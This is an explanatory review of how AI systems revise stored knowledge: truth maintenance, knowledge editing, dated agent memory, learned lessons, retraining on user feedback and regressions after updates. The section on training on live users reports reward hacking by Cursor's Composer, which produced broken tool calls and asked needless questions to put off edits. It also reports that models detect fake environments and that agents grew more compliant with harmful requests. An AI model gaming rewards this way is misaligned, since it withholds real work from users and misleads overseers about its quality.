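Once a system selects something to give up, it has to find everything that depended on it. A truth maintenance system, which Doyle introduced in 1979, stores the grounds for each conclusion. When those grounds fail, it withdraws the conclusion unless other grounds support it. *MemShift* (2026) also describes de Kleer's 1986 version, which labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it.

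Suppose a hospital's system has stored an interaction between drugs A and B on the strength of one study, and the study proves to be wrong. A dependency record lets the system work through the consequences:

| Stored item | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A interacts with B | the study | withdrawn |
| Alert for patient P | the interaction, and P takes both drugs | withdrawn |
| Alert for patient Q | the interaction, and Q takes both drugs; separately, B is unsafe with Q's kidney disease | kept for the kidney disease alone |
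| Advice to halve the dose of B for patients on A | the interaction | withdrawn |
| P takes A and B | P's prescriptions | kept |

Without the record, a maintainer might delete the interaction and leave P's alert in place. Deleting every alert that mentions both A and B would be just as bad, because Q would lose a valid warning. If a second study supported the interaction, the interaction and both alerts would stay. But the record cannot undo what people have already done, so if a doctor halved P's dose because of the advice, someone still has to review the prescription.

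Following the links takes little computation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies such records to conversations with language models, finds that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the record, with no further calls to a model.

Recording correctly what each conclusion depends on is difficult. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that classical methods solved the problem of withdrawing conclusions only for systems whose recorded grounds are correct, and a language model's account of why it stored something may be false. *Keep Your Receipts* therefore tests the account by removing evidence and rerunning the original process to see whether the stored item reappears. A log of what the model read can't replace this test because, according to *MemShift*, it only approximates what a conclusion depended on.

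New information can be related to an earlier conclusion without invalidating it. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains does not invalidate a traveller's itinerary, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one. TRACE first lists pairs of statements that might conflict, then checks each pair against the original observations.

Language models are poor at withdrawing conclusions, even when told what each conclusion depends on. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested three models on 350 scenarios with explicit dependencies, using three prompts. The models made at most 6% of the withdrawals they should have made, and only one of the 3,150 runs was entirely right. These results are a good reason to have ordinary code handle withdrawals instead.

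In the system described by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PACMI*, a language model judges which memory the new evidence replaces, and code then follows the links from that memory. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative. Following the links accounted for little of this advantage. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

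Each test case contained only six old memories, so the model that wrote the answers usually received the new evidence anyway. The links might matter more in a store with thousands of alerts, but the benchmark supplied correct links, and a real system would have to find them itself.

### Changing a fact in the weights

A trained network has no list of the grounds for what it has learned. For example, NELL's component for judging names learned from at least 100 stored examples per category, and each example could shift the component's weights a little. Removing a false example from the store would not remove its effect on the weights.

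Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a language model by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining the whole model. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The model's internal representation of a subject serves as a key, k, which the layer's weights, W, turn into a value from which later layers produce an answer. ROME finds a value v that leads to the new answer, then calculates new weights W′ such that

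W′k = v

while changing the output for other keys as little as possible. The equation covers two of the requirements of belief revision, accepting the new information and giving up little. Nothing in it requires the new fact to be consistent with related ones.

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests those related facts. Its builders take an edited fact and write questions whose answers should change with it, along with others whose answers should stay the same. *PropMEND* (2025) describes six types of question. To illustrate them, suppose an edit makes Tom a sibling of Maria, who already has a brother called Leo. The percentages come from *SUIT* (2025), which tested three editing methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects:

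| Question after the edit | Correct behaviour | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are Tom's siblings? | include Maria | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| What do Maria's siblings do for a living? | include Tom's job | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Who are the siblings of the author of a book that Maria wrote? | include Tom | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who are the siblings of "Mia", Maria's nickname? | include Tom | 100% | 100% | 13% |
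| Is Leo still Maria's brother? | yes | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Where was Maria born? | same answer as before | 60% | 50% | 22% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT preserved existing facts much better than MEMIT, the 2023 successor to ROME. But they made few of the other changes that logically follow from an edit, and they often disturbed other facts about the same subject. Small differences between the methods mean little, because the benchmark scores only edits that first pass a check on the new fact. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes of its own results, this can mean that each method is scored on a different set of edits.

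*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the original RippleEdits study, methods that edit a model's weights got fewer than half of the consequences of a new fact right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

One remedy is to edit the related facts at the same time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested this on 200 cases from MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions require two to four linked facts. The method scored 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method, and its advantage grew as questions required more linked facts.

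The improvement is real, but the score measures only whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, which is easier than giving the new answer. The method also received a list of the other facts that had to change. A maker using it on a deployed model would need such a list for every edit, so the problem of finding dependencies would remain.

Developers would also have to edit a deployed model repeatedly, and success on individual edits does not show that the model can withstand many of them. A proper test must compare the same model before editing and after hundreds or thousands of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does this at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits. Even if the model retained every edited fact, contradictions would accumulate wherever the facts that follow from an edit had not been updated too.

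### Relationships with dates

Facts that change often are easier to maintain outside the model's weights, in a store that an agent searches when it needs them. Some stored facts, such as where a person was born, never change, while others, such as which drug the person takes, may change next week. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) observes that agent memories generally treat both kinds the same way. Some memories overwrite the old value, and some use a language model to decide whether to update or delete it. Others rank newer entries first, which can make old facts that are still true harder to find.

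Overwriting a memory also erases its earlier versions. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly.

A store that dates its facts keeps the old relationship and records when it stopped being true. In *SodaMem* (2026), each fact has a start date, an end date and a status of active, superseded or invalid. The fact that Ms Hart takes biotin would be marked "superseded" if she had stopped taking it and "invalid" if she had never taken it.

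According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Graphiti, another memory system, also records when it learned each fact. Suppose Ms Hart stopped taking biotin on 1 May and the clinic found out on 10 May. With both dates recorded, a reviewer can see why a report from 5 May was still based on her taking it.

The dates help only if the system uses them when it searches. For *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and tested whether memory systems could find the current version. When a store kept every version and searched by similarity alone, it ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions. The old and new sentences about a cyclist's team, for example, both named the cyclist, so they matched the question about equally well.

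Graphiti did worse than its design suggests. In a smaller test on 150 facts, it marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as out of date, but its default search did not use the marks and ranked the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search prefer valid facts, it ranked the current fact first 83% of the time, and a language model that read the results answered correctly 89% of the time, up from 59%.

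Outdated results can lower a language model's accuracy even when the first result is correct. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for every question, but one of them also returned outdated versions further down. One language model answered 98% of the questions correctly without the outdated versions and only 33% with them. When each fact appeared with its year, the model scored 98% with both stores.

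Adding dates did not always solve the problem. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory of dated relationships led to 72 correct answers out of 81, while one that described the history in ordinary prose led to 79. The paper's explanation is that the dated memory also showed outdated values to the model that wrote the answers. Evidence from 81 questions is limited, but it suggests that developers should test how they present old facts as well as how they store them.

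A system also has to recognise that two sentences are about the same fact before it can mark one as superseded. In Murshed's test, a method that matched full names ranked the current fact first 97% of the time. The rate fell to 17% when later sentences used short forms, such as a surname alone. Hospitals would face a similar problem with brand and generic names for the same drug.

Letting a language model edit the store directly is riskier. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts most similar to a new one. It ranked the current fact first 95% of the time with a larger model and 85% with a smaller one. The smaller model also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new sentence had not mentioned. For 13% of the facts, the search no longer returned any version.

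Revision can also become less reliable with long use. *Ground Truth First* cites a test by Patel in which a self-maintaining memory system correctly answered 68% of questions about updated facts in short conversations, but only 28% in conversations 24 times as long. *STALE* (2026) tested models with 1,200 questions about 400 situations and found that they can keep using a memory even after recognising that it is outdated. They had particular trouble when one change should have invalidated other memories as well.

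## How do language-model systems turn use into lasting changes?

An agent's memory can hold lessons about how to do its work as well as facts about people and drugs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent that learns this way. In simplified form:

y = π(x, M(x))

Here x is a new task, M is the memory, M(x) is the small set of lessons the system retrieves from memory for that task, π is the language model, and y is what the agent does. After the task, the system adds a short summary of what happened to M. The agent may then act differently on later tasks, even though the weights of π have not changed. A developer can also change π itself by training it on users' responses to its output.

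Some developers fill M from a fixed set of examples before release and then freeze it, so the system is locked. Others let M grow during use, so the system is adaptive.

### From a mistake to a stored lesson

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on web tasks. One task was to find the date of a user's first purchase on a shopping site. An agent without memory looked at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. An agent with their memory system, ReasoningBank, retrieved hints from earlier tasks, went through the full order history and gave the right date.

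Suppose the first agent had to learn from its own mistake. With ReasoningBank, the process would run as follows:

1. A language model acts as judge. It reads the task, the agent's actions and the final page, then labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
2. The model rereads the attempt and writes at most three lessons. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it looks for the cause and a way to avoid it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short text, such as "check that a list is complete before answering from it".
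3. The system adds the lessons to a file, together with the task and the record of what the agent did. It does not merge or delete anything.
4. When a new task arrives, the system converts its wording into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It finds the most similar earlier task and puts that task's lessons into the agent's instructions.
5. The instructions ask the agent to discuss, at each step, whether to use each lesson before it acts.

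The search in step 4 compares the new task with old tasks, not with the text of the lessons. The lesson about incomplete lists would also help an agent find a product's oldest review, but a question about reviews may not look much like one about purchases, so the agent might never see the lesson.

Step 1 is a more obvious weak point. On the shopping tasks, the judge's labels were right only 72.7% of the time, so the system can store a failed method as a proven strategy. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the system performed similarly with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with one that was 100% accurate. Perhaps many lessons are general enough to be sound even when the label is wrong.

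### What an agent can write down

The same mistake would leave a different trace in other kinds of memory. The wording in this table is invented:

| Form | Possible text after the mistake | When the system writes it | When the agent sees it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode summary | "Gave the latest order date; the table showed only recent orders." | after each task | in later tasks |
| Rule from one episode | "For a first purchase, open the full order history." | after each task | in later tasks, at once |
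| Rule from several episodes | the same rule, on hold | after each task, but it stays inactive until other tasks support it | in later tasks, once active |
| Workflow | nothing, because the attempt failed | after a success | in later tasks on the same website |
| Strategy | "Check that a list is complete before answering from it." | after each task | when a new task resembles this one |
| Skill document | a new line in the instructions for questions about orders | when a revised version passes the system's checks | in later tasks that use the skill |

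In a simulated financial market, Lin and colleagues test all of these except workflows and ReasoningBank's strategies. The agent trades, sees the result, updates its notes and uses them in the next episode.

An agent can use a rule from one episode immediately, but the rule may be wrong. If the shop's history page happened to be broken that day, the agent might conclude that the site keeps no history. Waiting until several episodes support the same rule filters out such accidents, just as a program that learns ripple-down rules has to wait for more patients like F. But waiting also delays learning about rare situations, and if the agent misreads the same kind of page every time, its episodes will all support the same false rule.

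Ouyang and colleagues got more evidence from each task by having the agent attempt it five times and the model compare the attempts before writing any lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tested, this raised the success rate from 48.8% to 51.8% but required four extra attempts per task.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores workflows, which are routines that recur across tasks. A workflow has a description and a series of steps, each with the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and an action. The model that writes it replaces details with placeholders, so a search for "dry cat food" becomes one for "{product-name}". It also breaks tasks into parts, because an agent will search for products far more often than it will order cat food to a particular address. Workflows can build on one another. After learning to find a place by name on a map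 site, the agent used those steps to begin a longer workflow that looks up the place's zip code.

Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows only from attempts that a judge model labels successful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it therefore learns nothing from failures, or from attempts that went wrong and then recovered. *MAGNET* (2026) uses a similar memory for apps, where updates can make a stored routine obsolete. Its workflows contain only high-level steps, which can still work after an app's layout changes. The system finds a workflow by comparing a new instruction with workflow names such as "Search and Install an App".

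A skill document is longer and covers a whole type of task. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the system proposes several revised versions at each update point, and an acceptance rule determines whether one of them replaces the current text. Before saving a revision, some methods also test it on cases the agent has already seen. The skill documents grew longer under all five methods of writing them, but performance did not always improve with length.

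Similar tools store facts about users. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes Mem0, a general memory layer that extracts facts and preferences from interactions and keeps them in a graph that an agent can search. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a memory tool from Anthropic that lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. Software can therefore select what to keep during an ordinary exchange, and the user may not know what it has saved unless the product adds a review step.

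### How large are the claimed gains?

Wang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks. The agent started with no workflows and received the tasks one at a time. It completed 35.5% of them, compared with 23.5% for the best published agent without human-written guidance for these sites. The published agent also received each page's HTML code. When the researchers restricted it to the simplified pages their own agent used, it completed 15.0%.

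Many WebArena tasks share a template, so an agent could improve just by getting near-copies of tasks it had already done. Wang and colleagues checked this with a smaller test of one task from each template. Agent Workflow Memory completed 33.2% of these tasks and the restricted agent 20.5%, so most of the gain does not come from near-copies.

Ouyang and colleagues later tested both memories on 684 WebArena tasks with newer models:

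| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank helped all three models. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, it also raised the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired from 34.2% to 38.8%. These gains are useful but moderate, and the agents still failed about half of the web tasks.

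In a retest, the large gain from Agent Workflow Memory almost disappeared on two of the three models. Newer models may already find such routines without help. The retest also differed from the original in ways that could have hurt Agent Workflow Memory. It left out the map site, which had technical problems. In the original test, workflows had raised success on that site from 25.5% to 43.3%. The retest also used the same search method for every memory system, so the agent saw workflows from the most similar past task instead of the whole collection for the website. The paper reporting the retest also proposed a rival method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

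The evidence that learning from failures helps is weaker than the evidence for the main result. ReasoningBank completed 46.5% of 187 shopping tasks when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it learned from failures too, a difference of six tasks.

### Adding entries or rewriting the whole text

As notes accumulate, a system can add small entries to them or have a language model rewrite the whole text. Rewriting can merge duplicates and keep the notes short, but *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which it destroyed almost everything the system had learned.

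Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its notes as it works, was run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email.

| | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | – | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so in one step the model cut the notes from the length of a small booklet to that of a paragraph. The agent then did worse than it would have with no notes.

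When a model rewrites its notes, it loses anything it doesn't carry over. The new text can still read well, so a reader can't detect the loss from that text alone. Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower loss, in which repeated rewriting reduces instructions to short, generic advice. When other researchers used a model to improve instructions for writing software tests, it kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

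Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps its notes as a list of separate entries. A language model attempts the task in one call, draws lessons from the attempt in a second, and turns the lessons into a few new entries in a third. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so the model doesn't have to copy the old entries and can't accidentally omit one. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. The system removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

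Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of incremental updates by running ACE on AppWorld with and without them. The agent averaged 53.3% on two measures of completed tasks without any notes, 56.9% when ACE did not update its notes incrementally, and 70.3% when it did. The dramatic collapse is a single case from a rival system, but this comparison suggests that rewriting notes loses useful detail even without such a collapse.

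Adding entries gives the agent more text to process. In one test, ACE's longer notes roughly doubled that text, although caching (reusing computation for text the model has already processed) removed most of the extra charge. Some tasks do not need detailed notes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle for which one reusable rule may be enough.

Retrieving more lessons can also make an agent worse. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on the 187 shopping tasks, varying how many past tasks it drew lessons from. The agent completed 73 with no memory, 93 with lessons from one past task, 86 with two and 83 with four. The differences between the last three figures are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to retrieve more. ACE, by contrast, benefits from long notes, perhaps because it removes duplicates and tracks which entries help, while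 ReasoningBank keeps everything.

Neither method can make up for bad feedback. On a test of labelling items in financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without notes. ACE raised this to 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each attempt, but lowered it to 67.3% when it had to judge its own work. In AppWorld, ACE did well without receiving the correct answers because it got feedback on whether its code ran. A clear sign of success or failure seems to matter at least as much as the format of the notes.

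### Training on live users

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often do this in simulated environments, where a model can learn tricks that do not carry over to real work. Federico Cassano, a research lead at the code-editor company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and will try tricks to get a better reward.

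Cursor therefore also trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it in the product. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a site with courses on AI, the company described this method in March 2026. Cursor releases a version of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards and uses those rewards to train the model further. If the new version tests well, it replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

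A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed also helps training, because the method works best when the data come from the version being trained. Data from an older version would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each cycle needs a great deal of data because user responses are a noisy signal.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, and the first two differences are small. Whether an edit stays is also an imperfect measure of its quality, since users can keep a faulty edit without noticing the problem.

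The model also learned to exploit the rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarises two of Cursor's examples. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls, and it learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Delaying edits makes sense if the score depends on them, because users cannot reject an edit the model never makes. Cautious assistants also ask questions, so someone reading a single conversation might well mistake this for good behaviour.

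### Comparing the routes

| | Adding entries | Rewriting the notes | Retraining the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest effect | next task | next task | about five hours at Cursor |
| Can a person read the change? | yes, entry by entry | yes, by comparing versions | no, only test its effects |
| Removing one lesson | delete the entry | edit the text | no simple way |
| Extra text to process in each task | most | less | none |

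Adding entries can also be much faster than rewriting when there are many cases to learn from. On the financial documents, ACE took about an hour and a half to make its updates, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took about 18 hours.

A single lesson is hard to remove from retrained weights, just as false examples were hard to remove from NELL. If Composer picked up a bad habit from one week's data, Cursor could return to an earlier version, but it would also lose whatever else the model had learned since. When lessons are stored as separate entries, a maintainer can delete the bad one and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting entries that contain private information or advice that an expert knows to be wrong.

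Deleting an entry does not always remove its influence. If the workflow for finding a place turned out to be faulty, deleting it would still leave its steps in the zip-code workflow. To find them, the maintainer would need the kind of dependency record that truth maintenance systems keep.

Written lessons can also move from one model to another, and in one simulated market they achieved much of what retraining did. Lin and colleagues gave three smaller models skill documents written with a large model, Qwen3.8-Max. They compared the results with fine-tuning, which trained the smaller models' weights on records of the large model's work. The better document raised the trading score of the largest of the three by 1.96 points, against 2.19 for fine-tuning. On the smallest, it did slightly better than fine-tuning (0.27 against 0.14), and neither method made much difference on the middle one.

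Stored lessons can have unexpected effects even when people can read them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests after storing lessons from only harmless tasks. A reviewer could therefore have approved every lesson without noticing the change in the agents' behavior.

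## Why does correcting one error create others?

A revision can do harm even when the evidence for it is correct. Suppose the thyroid system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. An update repairs 50 of its 100 errors and breaks 30 cases that it used to get right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
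| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 30 cases that doctors could rely on now fail. An update that repaired 20 cases and broke none would also reach 92%, so a maintainer who looks only at accuracy can't tell the two updates apart.

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to AI systems that advise people. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, then investigated when and why updates fail to meet it. They use two measures:

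- Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 870/900, or 96.7%.
- Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example it is 50/80, or 62.5%, so more than a third of the errors are new.

The second measure is most useful for very accurate systems. If the new version made only ten errors in 1,000 cases, trust compatibility would be about 99% even if all ten were new.

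Real upgrades also fix some errors while creating others. Retrievers are search components that find passages for a language model to answer from. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword retriever with each of three neural ones on three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall but lost some questions that the keyword retriever had handled. On 648 financial questions, one replacement raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten from 306 to 462, gaining 184 questions and losing 28. Even small adjustments to the keyword retriever's settings lost two to four of the 306.

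### A lesson applied too widely

Some new errors arise because a lesson is right for the cases it came from but wrong for others it applies to. For example, the repair for patient F that dropped the TSH condition was right for F but wrong for E.

People who maintain hospital software make similar mistakes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in alerts that depended on how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or by injection. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a rule that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. For example, a rule written for tablets could treat a skin cream as if the patient had swallowed it.

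A few successful cases are weak evidence that a new rule won't cause errors elsewhere. If the rule is wrong for a quarter of the patients it covers, it still has about a 6% chance of being right for all ten of ten randomly chosen patients (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With 30 patients, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,600. But the extra cases help only if they include patients like E, for whom the rule fails.

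### Shared weights

A maintainer who edits a rule can at least see which patients meet its conditions. Retraining a model can change the result for any patient, because every result depends on the same weights. Suppose a simple model multiplies each test result by a weight and adds the products to get a score for hypothyroidism. Patient F's TSH is normal, so training can raise F's score only by giving more weight to low T4, which also raises patient E's score.

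Retraining can cause new errors even without new evidence. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Both models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second correctly classified only 94.5% of the cases the first got right. On a test set of 1,973 people, about 77 correct results became wrong, and a similar number of wrong results became correct. The models had low confidence in most of these cases, with a few exceptions. Over repeated trials, about 800 people, or 40% of the test set, were affected at least once.

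An updated language model can also fail on a problem that its predecessor solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) describes a word problem in which Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, gave $2,925, which would be correct if Judy taught only five classes in total from Monday to Friday.

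Sheng and Lu could predict only some of these errors by finding questions that the old model barely got right, and this worked less well as tasks got harder. No other single warning sign worked for every task or every update. Their models were fairly small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and some of their coding comparisons contained only 10 to 17 new errors, so the ranking of warning signs could change with more data.

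New errors are especially likely when developers add categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). If developers added a fifth diagnosis to the thyroid model, it would probably wrongly assign that diagnosis to some patients it had previously classified correctly.

### Which data should a new version learn from?

Makers can reduce instability by choosing the training data carefully. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four update strategies on four datasets about type 1 diabetes. The data contained about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under 20 who wore glucose monitors. The model had to predict which weeks would be high-risk, meaning weeks with more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL that each lasted at least three hours.

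The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date and simulated a series of updates under four strategies. The first never retrained the model. The second retrained it on the latest batch alone, the third on a random sample of all past data, equal in size to an average batch, and the fourth on all past data.

The table shows averages. The detection gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught. Arbitrariness measures how much a prediction depends on which examples were in the training data.

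| Strategy | AUROC | Detection gap by sex | by age | by caregiver's education | by household income | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.11 |
| Sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.07–0.08 |

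Retraining on the latest batch hardly improved AUROC. The random sample did better with about the same amount of data, so the advantage must come from covering a longer period. Using all past data left AUROC the same but made predictions less arbitrary, which suggests that stability depends more on the amount of data.

Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages show wider gaps for age, education and income than under the two strategies that used older data. For sex, however, using only the latest batch gave the smallest gap of any strategy.

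From one version to the next, between 0% and 7% of predictions changed. Some of these changes may be corrections rather than new errors. Predictions were unstable for a larger share of older children than younger ones (4.2% versus 1.3%), and for a larger share of children from lower-income households than higher-income ones (5.4% versus 3.6%). With 496 participants, these percentages represent few children, so the differences need to be confirmed in larger groups.

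All the models were also weak, since an AUROC of 0.65 is not much better than guessing. Bilionis and colleagues found that models with nearly equal performance disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. When many different models fit the data about equally well, a child's result can depend on which one the retraining happens to produce.

### Software that relied on the old output

Improving a system can break other programs that depend on its output. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a company that scans receipts and checks them against a list of fake names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. Suppose the maker of the scanning software updates it to favor likely words. The software now reads "G00gle" as "Google", which is usually a sensible correction, but the fraud check then misses the fake.

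They also simulated updating the character reader with more data, in which a quarter of the labels for "i", "l", "o" and "0" were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on capital "Z" fell from 79% to 21%, although the labels for "Z" were correct. To read a fake name such as "ZUP", the program has to get all three letters right, so its chance of error is one minus the product of the three accuracies. That chance rose from 49% to 85%, even though, judging by these figures, the reader's combined accuracy on "U" and "P" had improved.

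Rules that people maintain by hand can fail in the same way. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often causes an underactive thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid (TSH) test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

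In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still searched for code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients' records used the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for a year, so at first nothing looked wrong. The number of alerts then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started.

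Adam Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the system for a study of such software. The alert he had chosen as his example failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The alert had appeared 23,519 times in those three years, and Wright and colleagues estimate that it should have appeared 33,293 times. The difference of 9,774 is larger than the number of patients who missed a reminder, because one patient can trigger the alert repeatedly.

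The discovery led the team to graph the activity of all 201 alerts in use. They noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should match, so both conditions were always false. The reminder did not work for 850 days and failed to appear an estimated 176,708 times.

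Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. Any test at the time would have covered the intended rule, and the hospital did not recheck the others. The manual change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Rerunning a stored case of a two-year-old with no lead test, like the cornerstone cases kept for GARVAN-ES1, would have exposed the mistake.

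A third fault followed a software upgrade and produced about 859,000 unwanted alerts, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Users complained at once, but people rarely notice when an alert fails to appear. In a survey of 29 hospital information chiefs, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. They were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common such faults are. However, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

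### Users who knew when to trust the old version

People also adapt to a system's weaknesses. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor learns over a year that a program is reliable for elderly patients. Its maker then releases a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts it for them.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which paid online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended a label and was right 80% of the time. The worker could accept the label or compute the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always failing on blue squares.

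After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made only a subset of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and the workers' performance improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Those workers did worse than they would have with no update, though their performance later stabilised.

The payments help explain why. A worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average at 80% accuracy (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who knew exactly when to reject it would earn 3.2 cents per object, and the update would raise this to only 3.4. Knowing where Marvin failed was therefore worth far more than the extra accuracy.

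The researchers penalized mistakes heavily to imitate high-stakes work, and workers saw the result of each decision immediately. A doctor who predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days has to wait to find out, so relearning could take much longer.

### Are release notes enough?

Hatherley argues that updates also create a problem he calls update opacity, in which even an expert who inspects the system can't say why it now gives a different output for the same input. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with identical findings, one before an update and one after, and the system gives them different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't always better, and the doctor can't examine the reasons for the change. She may defer to the newer diagnosis out of fatigue or because it comes from the latest version. Tools that explain the current model's outputs don't help, because they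 don't compare that model with the old one.

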